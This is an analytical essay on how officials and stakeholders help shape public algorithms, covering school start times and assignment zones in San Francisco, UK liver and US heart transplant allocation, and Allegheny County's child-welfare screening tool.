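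She now knows that going from B to C spares 12 schools a big move for about $17,000 each, while going from C to E spares 8 more for $75,000 each. She could not have told a researcher this at the start. She may decide to stop at C, or she may untick the first box, find D, and ask the principals whether joint training is worth $500,000 a year. Boston's policymakers had to set weights for the objective function, whereas she sees the trade-offs as she works and only has to decide whether each one is acceptable.

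The round ends when the official wants something that none of the boxes covers. For example, two schools may share a playing field, so they must not finish at the same time. She takes this to the researchers, who add the constraint and generate a new batch of timetables. A goal can still be left out if nobody in the room thinks of it, though people probably notice an omission more readily when they are looking at an actual timetable.

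### Two teams waiting for each other

Delarue and colleagues support the approach with a small mathematical model of two teams with complementary skills and a shared goal. Each team needs the other's progress before it can continue. Officials struggle to say what is wrong with a timetable until they see it, and researchers cannot correct it until officials tell them. The model's main result, as the researchers explained it to UVA Darden, is that reducing this dependence matters more than making either team more productive.

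A simplified calculation, which is not the researchers' own, shows how waiting for each other can lengthen a project. Suppose a project has ten stages, and in each stage the officials and the researchers each have a task that is equally likely to take one day or three. Each team then averages two days per stage. If neither team may start the next stage until both have finished, every stage lasts as long as its slower task. At least one team needs three days in three stages out of four, so a stage averages 2.5 days and the project takes 25 days on average.

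If each team instead works through its ten tasks without waiting for the other, the project ends when the later team finishes, after about 22 days on average, although nobody has worked any faster. This saves time because one team's slow days can overlap with the other's quick ones. If the teams still waited for each other, the researchers would have to shorten all their tasks by more than 40% to save as much time.

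Officials can't work entirely without researchers, but the spreadsheet let them answer many of their own questions. The researchers conclude that better interactive tools deserve investment ahead of faster algorithms. This doesn't quite fit their own case, because the spreadsheet depended on a fast algorithm. At Boston's speed, each new batch of timetables would have meant a long wait. The lesson seems right for a district whose software is already fast enough to produce new timetables during a meeting.

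### What changed in August 2021

Before the pandemic, San Francisco's schools started at 19 times between 7:40 and 9:30, according to SFUSD (2021), though Darden counts up to 18. On 25 May 2021, SFUSD announced that every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The 50-minute gaps would let one bus serve three schools. KTVU's *State officials withhold funds from SFUSD for noncompliance* reported that high schools got the two later times. Many neighbouring elementary schools would also finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together.

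The journal article counts all 133 schools as having updated schedules, but many kept their start times, 48 of them according to the district's announcement. Another 9 were to move by less than 10 minutes, 18 by 15 to 30 minutes, 37 by 40 to 50 minutes, and 15 by an hour or more. These figures add up to 127, not 133. Three schools that combine elementary and middle grades did not move to 9:30 until autumn 2022, according to SFUSD (2022).

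By these numbers, the plan was considerably less disruptive than Boston's. About 62% of the schools on the list changed their start time, compared with 84% in Boston. The median change was between 15 and 30 minutes across all the listed schools, and 40 to 50 minutes among those whose times changed. Boston's median was an hour. No San Francisco school had to open before 7:50, whereas some Boston families had been told of a 7:15 start.

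Delarue and colleagues report that the district saved more than $5 million a year on transport, whereas the district had forecast about $3 million in May 2021. The two figures may use different baselines, and the higher one comes from the people who designed the schedule, but both are evidence of a real saving.

### The survey of 2022

In late April 2022 the district began sending families and staff at its elementary and K–8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools a three-minute survey about which of the three start times they preferred and how well the current ones were working. It did not send the survey to high-school families, whose children the later starts were meant to help most. INFORMS's press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) claims that the redesign improved teenagers' well-being, but a survey of younger children's families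 could not have shown that.

Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Far fewer people appear to have answered. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster that analyses the data, counts 6,304 responses, including 531 with the satisfaction question left blank. If 27,000 is the number of people invited, about 23% replied. That would fit the poster's finding that response rates ranged from under 10% at one group of schools to almost 50% at others.

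On a scale from 1, very unsatisfied, to 5, very satisfied, the average was 3.26, a little above neutral. The average differed between groups:

| Group | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

Reweighting the answers to match the district's racial make-up raised the average by only 0.02, and reweighting by school raised it by 0.04. So the sample was not badly unbalanced on the characteristics the analyst could check. But reweighting cannot correct for differences within a group. If angry parents at a school were more likely than contented ones to answer the email, or the reverse, the adjusted figure has the same error as the raw one. Schools with higher response rates did report slightly lower satisfaction.

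Satisfaction varied most with whether people got the time they wanted. Parents who got their first choice averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. Satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 points for each minute that a school had moved later, or 1.5 points for a 50-minute move if the relation held that far. Elementary families were evidently not enthusiastic about the late starts that sleep research supports for teenagers. The survey came months after the change, so some parents had probably come to prefer a time because they had already arranged their lives around it.

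### Why the plan survived

Interactive optimisation is one of several possible explanations, because San Francisco also differed from Boston in many other ways. California's Senate Bill 328 required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by July 2022. San Francisco's superintendent therefore could not calm protests for long by returning to the old timetable, as Boston's could, without breaking the law. The bill did not require elementary schools to change their start times, but when older students start later, the buses have to carry younger students first.

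The pandemic also helped. Most schools had changed their hours for remote teaching and again when students returned, and nobody had used the pre-pandemic schedule for over a year. Delarue calls this an opportunity to start with a clean slate. A new start time is less disruptive for a parent who already has to rearrange childcare in August than for one whose arrangements have worked for years.

Other districts also changed their hours around the time of reopening, which gives a rough check on this explanation. Chalkbeat's *Denver is standardizing school start times to improve bus service* describes a move to three start windows and complaints from families about changes they had not expected. Philadelphia also adopted three start times, and WHYY's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule running counter to doctors* reports that some principals felt blindsided and that many high schools were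 to start *earlier*. Reopening may have made new timetables easier to push through, but people evidently still objected to them. In San Francisco, too, ABC7 News reported that many parents "sounded off" about the new times at a school board meeting in May 2021.

It is also unclear how much the people affected took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes Boston's failure to stakeholders who felt excluded, and lists parents and principals among those who used the San Francisco tools. The journal article's abstract mentions only policymakers. The district had its new times by April, announced them in May and surveyed families a year later, so most parents can't have had much part in choosing them. Delarue gave a simpler account of Boston in Georgia Tech's *Driving Change in Urban Systems* (2024). He said that the change would have been a net benefit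 but would have left one group worse off, and that the school system decided this was not worth it.

On that account, the smaller moves in San Francisco may explain the outcome better than any feeling of inclusion. The tool may still deserve some credit because, according to INFORMS, officials could see how each choice would disrupt existing routines, which Boston's citywide totals had not shown. A fair reading is that the law forced a decision, reopening made the change easier, and the spreadsheet helped officials find a version that most families could live with. No comparison district faced the same law and reopening with a single computed timetable, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

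Drossman and colleagues have since run a controlled test of a narrower claim, that giving feedback on successive proposals leads to better solutions than stating all preferences at once. They limited the problem to 10 San Francisco schools with 5,857 students, which still left 59,049 possible timetables. Language models played the stakeholders. Each had a hidden formula for scoring timetables but described its preferences in ordinary words, as a principal might. Another language model, connected to optimisation software, proposed timetables and revised them.

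Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated stakeholder ended with its best possible timetable 65% of the time. With a single exchange, it did so 17% of the time, even when it tried to give all the relevant information at the start. This supports iterating, at least when the stakeholder has a fixed preference that is hard to put into words. A real principal may not have a fixed preference, and she has to agree on a timetable with people who want something else.

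### How the district assigned children to schools

In San Francisco's school assignment system, families participated in a different way, by ranking the schools they wanted each year. Stanford's *Can Redesigning Lottery-Based School Choice Promote Diversity of Enrollment Across a City?* recounts that the school board introduced the system in 2011. When a school had too many applicants, priority rules put some children ahead of others, partly according to their census tract, and a lottery settled ties.

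Algorithms of this kind come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who pursue their own interests. In the best-known version, called deferred acceptance, every child first applies to the school at the top of the family's list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected children then apply to the next school on their lists, where they may displace children with lower priority. The process stops when every child either has a place or has been rejected by every school on the family's list. If families can list as many schools as they like, none can gain by listing them out of its true order of preference.

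In 2018 the board voted to replace the system, even though its guarantee treated everyone alike on paper. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, explain that the system frustrated families and did not promote educational equity in practice. They compared the values its designers had hoped to support, including transparency, equity and community, with the conditions under which families used it. They concluded that the algorithm's assumptions about families' priorities, constraints and goals did not hold, and that these assumptions overlooked barriers that fall hardest on poorer families.

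A ranked list is a good guide to what a family wants only if the family knows the schools and could send a child to any of them. A mother who works shifts may have no chance to visit a dozen schools, and she may leave out the one she likes best because she cannot get her son there by eight. The algorithm can then work correctly and give her the first choice on her list, even though she preferred another school. A check on whether families got their listed choices would count this as a success.

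### What a ranking of fixed options leaves out

Even well-informed families with no such obstacles can only rank the schools that exist. For example, a city might have two neighbourhoods of 100 families, each with a school of 100 places. Every family would most like a school with children from both neighbourhoods, but neither school is mixed, and no family wants to be the only one to cross the city. So all 200 families rank their local school first. The algorithm gives every family its first choice, and both schools stay segregated.

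The families ranked schools honestly, and the algorithm satisfied their rankings as well as any algorithm could. But they had no way to say "we would travel if others did too", or that they would rather have a better local school than a place elsewhere. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. Two parents may put the same school last, one because of its teaching and the other because of the bus journey, and a better bus would help only the second. Asking people what the whole system should achieve, as designers of transplant rules have done, avoids some of these problems.

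Rankings have advantages. They are concrete, they take effect directly, and officials cannot easily reinterpret them. People may endorse integration in a survey but choose otherwise for their own child, in which case the ranking arguably reflects their preferences more accurately. It therefore makes sense to use rankings to allocate places, as long as nobody treats them as a vote on how the school system should look.

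The start-time tool also gave officials a list of options. If no timetable on the list was acceptable, the researchers could add a constraint and generate others, whereas parents who disliked every school on their form could not ask for a different form.

### Drawing the zones

In December 2020 the board approved a replacement policy for elementary schools. It divides the city into zones that each contain several schools, and families rank the schools within their zone. The district wants to balance diversity, predictability and closeness to home, but these goals conflict. Suppose four equally large neighbourhoods lie in a row, and 80%, 70%, 30% and 20% of their children come from low-income families. The only way to form two connected zones of equal size is to cut the row in the middle, which gives one zone with 75% low-income children and another with 25%. A single zone would have 50%,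 but some children might then have to cross the whole city.

A balanced zone does not guarantee balanced schools, because families still sort themselves when they rank the schools inside it. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, the Stanford researchers therefore proposed combining zones with reserves, which are places set aside for particular groups.

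In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo involve stakeholders in designing the boundaries. As with the timetables, the software draws candidate maps, people say what is wrong with them, and their objections become requirements for the next maps. Local people may know, for example, that a boundary that looks tidy on a map runs along a hill too steep for a five-year-old to walk up. SFUSD's *Student Assignment Policy Research Partnerships* lists Salehi and Nguyen, who criticised the old algorithm, as partners who would interview families about their needs and then involve them directly in the design. In the same document, SFUSD asks the start-time team to ensure each zone offers a range of start and end times.

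The board approved guidelines for zones before it had a map of them, much as Boston's committee approved goals before families saw any start times. The difficult decisions about particular streets still had to be made. According to Stanford HAI, the new system was first due to start in the 2024–25 school year. By August 2023 the date had moved to 2026, according to WiDS Worldwide's *Student Assignment Design and Public Sector Research Collaborations* (2023), and Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues also expect the policy to begin in 2026–27. Stanford expected 5,000 new students to start at 58 elementary schools in August 2026. None of these accounts records a child receiving a place under the new zones, so they don't show whether the district has carried out the policy.

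## Organ transplants: deciding what an allocation score should maximise

When a liver becomes available in the United Kingdom, a formula ranks the patients who could receive it. Patients supply only blood tests and a medical history, whereas San Francisco's families could list the schools they wanted. Other people decide what the ranking should achieve. Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to offer most livers from donors who have suffered brain-stem death. On its web page about the change, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it predicted more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

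Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to hospitals by geographical zone, and that each hospital prioritised its own patients by estimated need. Ranking patients only by need can give a liver to someone who will not live long after the operation, while ranking them only by survival after the operation can give it to someone who could safely have waited. In November 2014 a working group recommended ranking patients by how much they would benefit from a transplant, an approach that NHS Blood and Transplant describes as combining need with utility.

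### Five years with a liver and five years without

For a given patient and a given liver, the score is

benefit = (expected survival over five years with this liver) − (expected survival over five years on the waiting list)

Statisticians estimated each term with a Cox model. The model starts from a baseline curve showing the share of typical patients still alive after each length of time, then raises or lowers the risk according to a patient's age, blood tests and other characteristics. Cancer patients have their own models. Nothing that happens after five years affects the score.

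Two invented patients show what the limit does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 27 | 3 years | 38 years | 35 years | 2 years |
| Man of 64 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The limit removes 33 of the 35 years the woman would gain and 7 of the man's 11, so he ranks first. If she too would die within a year without a transplant, they would each score 4 years, although she would gain 37 years and he would gain 11. In the original example, she would rank above him only if the limit exceeded 14 years.

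Real scores show a similar pattern. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations objected that the five-year limit on predicted survival underestimates the benefit for younger people. (PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.) The organisations quoted a modelling study by Attia and colleagues (2024), which found that some older patients who were too well to qualify for the list would outrank many younger ones with severe disease. The median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. With a transplant, it was 1,599 and 1,573 days, both close to the limit of 1,826.

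If older patients do die that much sooner on the list, the score is right to treat them as urgent, and the only complaint is about the years it ignores. But the waiting-list predictions are doubtful. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so the records contain little data on longer waits. Doctors also tended to transplant the sickest patients first, which makes those who remain look healthier than they otherwise would. To correct for this, the original model gave extra weight to people who stayed on the list but resembled those who had left it for a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged in a November 2021 methods paper that this correction produced wide margins of error.

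The scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and the patient groups argued that enough had since accumulated to count further ahead. Better data cannot determine how far ahead the score should count. One could defend the present limit because it counts everyone's next five years equally, but it fits poorly with an official aim of gaining life-years.

### Cancer patients and the baseline curve

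In the scheme's first full year, people with primary liver cancer made up 21% of the waiting list and received 12% of the transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant ran 14 simulations of that year, with 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. The simulations differed mainly in which years of patient data they used for the baseline curve for survival on the list.

| Version | Deaths, or removals because of worsening health | Livers going to cancer patients | Patient-years of survival |
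|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 61 | 12% | not estimated |
| Score as then in use | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Newer records, earliest baseline year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Older records, latest group of years | 52 | 24% | 3,659 |
| Recommended update | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Across all 14 versions, predicted deaths and removals stayed between 42 and 52, while the share of livers going to cancer patients ranged from 2% to 24%. The working group rejected versions that gave these patients less than 10% of the livers or more than their share of the waiting list. It also distrusted the observed curves, which were based on very few long waits, and replaced them with curves built from published survival figures.

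The version the group recommended produces 200 fewer patient-years than the score then in use, a loss of about 5%. The group accepted this loss to divide livers more evenly, and chose among baseline curves to do so. That goal is defensible, but it is not in the formula, so a patient who read the formula would not have found it. Reserving a share of livers for cancer patients would have made the goal explicit.

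The update also gave a larger share of livers to older patients. Patients in their sixties made up 32% of the list, and their share of transplants rose from 37% to 43% in the recommended version. The share going to patients aged 17 to 29 fell from 9% to 7%. NHS Blood and Transplant attributed this to treating cancer patients, who tend to be older, more equitably. That may explain the shift, but it doesn't address the complaint about the five-year limit, which also affects young patients when the people they are competing with don't have cancer.

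New estimates came into use on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion by its committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set one factor in the non-cancer models, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

A formal review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response of 29 September 2025 to the review's draft report, lists the draft's recommendations, which include a simpler, need-based score that measures quality of life and does not use age unadjusted. The draft also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's score. These proposals would change the score's objective, which the 2022 update had only re-estimated. Some people with PSC wait for years with constant infections or an itch that prevents sleep, yet the benefit score counts a day of such illness the same as a day of good health.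 The review found no validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, so a new score would need a new proxy.

In the winter of 2025–26, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. PSC Support had already complained that some agreed adjustments had gone unimplemented for more than five years, and had asked for computer systems that could keep up with agreed changes.

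### Choosing between patients, or between results

American officials have tried to involve more people in setting the priorities. In 2018 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, decided to replace tiers of patients with a points system called continuous distribution. The aim is to remove the hard boundaries between tiers (OPTN, 2024). Lungs are already allocated this way. Heart allocation still uses six levels of urgency, which combine with blood group and distance to make 68 tiers.

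A points system needs a weight for each patient attribute. The network invites anyone to compare two attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and say which should matter more when all else is equal. Researchers on kidney exchange have instead described two patients and asked which one should get the kidney. Others have since put the same question to language models.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that both kinds of question confuse means with ends. People care about how many patients live, for how long and who gets left out, and few can work out how a setting such as the weight on distance affects those results.

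Suppose one heart arrives each week, and so does one urgent patient, who would gain 3 years of life from it. A stable patient would gain 12. If asked to choose between the two, many people would pick the urgent patient because the other can wait. But another urgent patient arrives the following week, and the stable patient keeps waiting until he is urgent too. Over a year, the 52 hearts add 156 years of life, whereas giving them to stable patients would add 624. People may still prefer to treat urgent patients first, since the opposite rule leaves them to die, but they can't see this difference in total years when they are asked only to choose between two patients.

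Questions about pairs capture beliefs that totals miss, such as that a hospital owes a dying patient its next heart whatever this does to the average, or that nobody should lose a place in the queue after years of waiting. Two policies with identical totals can treat individuals very differently. Asking about results therefore suits the choice of an overall objective, while duties like these may fit better as constraints.

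### How the questions reveal the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues describe an allocation system by six results. Four are years of life gained per heart, one-year survival among listed patients who get no transplant, the share of patients who receive a heart within a year, and the distance hearts travel. The other two are transplant rates for disadvantaged groups: patients from economically distressed communities, and patients who are hard to match because they have blood group O or antibodies against many donors.

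Each question compares two hypothetical allocation systems. In one example, Option B would give 0.7 more years of life per heart than Option A and 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year, but 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities. The respondent picks A or B, or says the two are too close to call. The systems need not be achievable, since the aim is only to learn how the respondent trades one result against another.

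The method rescales each of the six results to run from 0 to 1, with higher always better. It assumes that a person's utility, meaning how good she judges the system to be overall, is a weighted sum of these results, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This assumption rules out thresholds, such as refusing any system that transplants fewer than half of a disadvantaged group. But the researchers prove that without some such assumption, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of results.

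A case with only two results shows how an answer narrows the weights. Let w be the weight on life-years and 1 − w the weight on waiting-list survival. Option A scores 0.8 and 0.4, and Option B scores 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who prefers A must have

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w), so w > 0.4

Next she sees C, with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, and D, with 0.4 and 0.8. If she prefers D, her w is below 0.7. A third question testing whether w is above or below 0.55 would halve the remaining range. With six results, the possible weights fill a region in five dimensions, and each answer rules out part of that region.

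The algorithm begins with up to 30 questions that each cut through the centre of the region. This is fast but can stall, so a sieving phase follows if the region is still too large. The sieve spreads millions of candidate sets of weights across the space and turns each into a hypothetical system with the same proportions. The respondent's favourite among these systems has nearly the same proportions as her own weights, so finding it reveals them. The algorithm draws a small random sample, asks her to rank the sample by choosing between pairs, and discards every candidate that, given her answers, cannot beat the current favourite. It repeats this until few candidates remain. If she answers consistently, the result is within 0.05 of her true weights, a distance the researchers chose.

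In simulations with six results, asking random questions had not reached the target after 250 questions, and the sieve alone needed more than 100. The combined method needed about as many questions as the most efficient existing algorithm, and had 30% less error when the simulated person sometimes answered wrongly.

### What 26 people answered

Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering about 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded another 22 who gave up, typically within the first few questions. More than half of those who finished held doctorates. The researchers note that 26 is comparable to the number of large American heart-transplant centres, but this doesn't make the respondents representative of transplant doctors, let alone patients.

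The dropout rate suggests that many people found the task tedious or hard to follow. A change of 0.7 in average life-years per heart is harder to picture than a dying patient, even with death counts beside it. To check the learned weights, the researchers asked each respondent 10 more questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% after excluding those that were too close to call. Random guessing would get about half right. The paper also reports a figure of 93.6%, but this counts a wrong prediction as right if the predicted difference was small.

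A high score also doesn't prove that people understood the question, because the answers of someone who read only the top row of the screen would be very easy to predict. The average weights fall almost exactly in the order of the rows on the screen shown in the paper, with life-years at the top. That is also a sensible order of importance, so unless the researchers shuffled the rows between respondents, we can't tell from the answers whether people were responding to importance or to position on the screen.

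Thirteen respondents explained some of their choices in words, which made it possible to compare the weighted sum with three language models. The models used these explanations and the respondents' earlier answers to predict their remaining answers. The best model predicted 79.2% correctly, and the weighted sum 82.3%. The difference is four answers out of 130, so a larger sample might reverse the order.

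### From the weights to a policy

The researchers averaged everyone's weights and computed a policy from the result. Using records of real donors and patients from January to March 2019, they worked out in hindsight which allocation would have scored best. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices using only information available at the time. When a heart arrives, the network adds a correction to each patient's predicted gain in life-years, and the heart goes to the patient with the highest total. The table compares this policy with the current rules and with a "greedy" rule that always picks the largest predicted gain, in a simulation of April to December 2019.

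| Result | Average weight | Current rules | Greedy rule | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
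| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Overall utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

Perfect foresight would have given a utility of 0.466. The optimised policy reached 95% of that and the current rules reached 66%, though the current rules were not designed to maximise these respondents' utility.

Stakeholders disagree considerably about the weights. The weight on life-years had a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.17, and the weight on hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation larger than its mean. This disagreement matters less for deciding whether to replace the current rules than for choosing among new policies. The optimised policy does at least slightly better than the current rules on everything except distance, so only someone who cared a great deal about distance would prefer the current rules. Among new policies, helping hard-to-match patients can reduce the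 life-years gained, so the choice depends more on how people weigh the two.

A more serious worry is that the policy is evaluated with the same kind of predictions it uses to choose patients. On the ranges the researchers used for each result, about nine-tenths of the improvement in utility comes from life-years, which are estimated with Cox models, the same method that caused problems in Britain. If the model overestimates how much a patient would gain, she becomes more likely to get the heart, and the overestimate is then counted as a benefit of the policy. The doubling of life-years therefore needs to be checked against how long patients actually lived.

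The six results also leave out quality of life while waiting, which the British patient groups wanted included.

### When doctors work around the rules

The simulation replays what patients and donors did in 2019, so it cannot show how doctors would respond to a new rule. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that they would respond strongly. In 2018 a new heart allocation rule gave high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart, and lower priority to those with a longer-lasting implanted pump. The share of transplant patients who had been on a balloon pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The researchers call this the device game, because the balloon pump can move a patient up the queue and carries its own medical risks.

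The researchers grant that doctors can have legitimate medical reasons for using the balloon pump. A doctor who believes the tiers underrate her patient's danger may choose the pump to get him a heart in time, which both reflects her medical judgment and gets around the rule. Comparing how sick balloon-pump patients were before and after 2018 would help show how much of the pump's use was due to medical need and how much to the rule. If the later patients were much healthier, the rule probably changed the treatment. The researchers propose random audits with penalties for unjustified device use, but auditors would have to consider a doctor's reasons.

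Organisations that collect organs also depart from the ranking. They may bypass the queue when an organ could spoil before someone accepts it, and they did so in 2% of kidney cases in 2020 and 18% in 2023. Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that this was necessary, because the number of discarded organs also rose. The rate of such exceptions fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal scrutiny began in 2025. So the organisations had some choice, but we can't tell whether the exceptions they abandoned were bad ones without knowing whether more organs then went to waste.

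In Britain, by contrast, hospitals' own decisions seem to have helped. In the official simulation, cancer patients would have received about 5% of livers in the scheme's first year if every liver had gone to the top-ranked patient. They actually received 12%, which was closer to what the working group later decided was fair. The simulation simplified matters, so the hospitals' decisions may not explain the whole difference.

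### Who would adopt a computed policy?

A policy computed from people's goals takes effect only when a body with authority adopts it. In Britain, the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the liver review's recommendations went to the medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant. In the United States, the heart allocation rules are still under review eight years after the network's board chose continuous distribution as its goal.

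Transparency could also be an obstacle. The British patient groups wanted a score that they could calculate, understand and appeal against. Patients can find their place on a list of 68 tiers, clumsy as it is, but they cannot easily dispute a neural network's correction. The greedy rule is much easier to explain and reached 92% of the best possible utility, compared with 95% for the network, but it gave transplants to fewer hard-to-match patients than the current rules do. A committee could use the computed policy as a benchmark and look for a points system that comes close to it, with a few extra points for patients whose blood group or antibodies make a match unlikely.

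## Child-welfare screening: a score for placement, a decision about need

Transplant scores estimate how long patients will live, and doctors can eventually check those estimates against what happened. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a score that predicts the child-welfare system's own decision about whether to remove the child from home within two years. But the screeners have to decide whether the child is at risk and somebody should visit.

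### What the screener decides and what the tool predicts

The county's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year. A screener either screens a call in, which sends a social worker to the family's home, or screens it out. The county has the resources to investigate about 40% of calls, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021). Visiting a family needlessly burdens them, but a child can die if a screener wrongly screens out a call.

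Screeners know what the caller said, and they can look up the family's records, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses such records into a score from 1 to 20. It does not use the call itself, so first reports of a broken arm and of an untidy kitchen could get the same score. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, although a supervisor may decide otherwise.

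The first version of the tool predicted both removal from home and a further report to the hotline. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, explains that it dropped further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the second version, which had a changed target, to December 2018. Removal is at least a serious outcome, and the county expects it to depend less on chance and the habits of individual staff than further reports do.

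### Why the proxy can misrank children

Many children at risk never need to leave home. For example, a social worker may visit and find that a parent needs addiction treatment, which may make the child safe. A comparison of two hypothetical children shows how a score that predicts removal from home would rank such a case.

| Child | Chance of removal within two years | Chance of serious harm without a visit | Chance of serious harm after a visit |
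|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Ben | 5% | 30% | 10% |

Ana's family has a long record and already sees a social worker, so another visit would add little. Ben's father has just started drinking again. The placement score ranks Ana first, but a visit would prevent serious harm to 5 in 100 children like Ana and to 20 in 100 like Ben. A perfect forecast of harm would also rank Ana first. The screener needs to know how much harm a visit would prevent, which neither the placement score nor a forecast of harm measures.

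Another weakness of the records is that removal is the agency's own decision. If staff have been quicker to remove children from certain kinds of family, a model trained on their decisions will give those families higher scores. If a visit helped and the child stayed at home, the record shows no removal, so the case looks as if it was never risky. The county also learns the outcome only for families it investigated, which data scientists call the selective labels problem.

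The score could also affect the agency's priorities. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if screeners start to prioritise likely removals, they would mostly investigate families that the agency goes on to separate. Families who could use other help would get less of it, and people would come to see the agency as an adversary.

Removal is still an informative proxy. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in a Colorado county and linked its scores to hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with maltreatment.

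### Learning from cases where screeners agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the records agencies already have of their staff's past decisions to correct what the algorithm is trained to predict. When screeners consistently decide a kind of case the same way, the method treats their decision as the right answer. For all other cases, it keeps the recorded outcome.

Only one screener decides each call, so the researchers can't count how many others would have agreed. Instead, they train a model to predict from the records whether a screener investigated, and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, screeners made that decision in at least 95% of such cases.

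That could still be one person's habit, because a screener on the night shift may have handled nearly all the calls of a certain kind. The researchers therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. They list the screeners' influences from the largest, s₁, to the smallest, sₖ, and calculate

m = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + k·sₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

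With ten equally influential screeners, m is 5.5. If one has an influence of 10 and the other nine have 0.1 each, m is about 1.4. In the Allegheny analysis, a case qualified if m was above 4 and more than 80% of the influence pushed towards the predicted decision. It also qualified if every screener's influence was negligible.

For qualifying cases, the researchers replace the removal record with the screener's decision, then train the final model on the mixed labels. They prove that the mixed labels are on average at least as accurate as the removal records alone if, among the qualifying cases, screeners' decisions match the child's real need at least as often as the removal records do. Suppose 200 cases qualify and the removal records are right in 120 of them. If the screeners are right in 180, the swap cuts the number of wrong labels from 80 to 20. If they are right in only 100, the swap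 leaves 100 wrong labels instead of 80. The data don't record real need, so an agency has to judge from its knowledge of the work whether its screeners are right at least as often as the removal records.

The team tested the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had the tool. They compared the investigated cases that each model ranked highest on whether the child was removed, whether the investigator confirmed the allegations, and whether the agency offered the family services. None of the models was trained on the last two outcomes. The model trained on removals ranked confirmed cases and families later offered services too low. A model trained only on screeners' decisions did much better on both but considerably worse on removals. The model trained on mixed labels did better than the removal model on confirmed allegations and services, and identified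 removals about as well.

So screeners had been responding to kinds of risk that the removal score does not capture. The evidence is a little circular, though, because investigators work in the same system as screeners and may share their ideas about which families need attention. The comparison also covers only families whom screeners chose to investigate. Calls involving a Black child made up 40.5% of all calls, but 48.8% of the top-ranked quarter under the removal model and 50.0% under the mixed labels, so the method did little to change racial disparities.

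### When all the experts share a bias

Agreement among experts may come from a shared prejudice. To test the effect of such a prejudice, the researchers used real emergency-department records and simulated 20 experts who decide which patients need priority. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs priority above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

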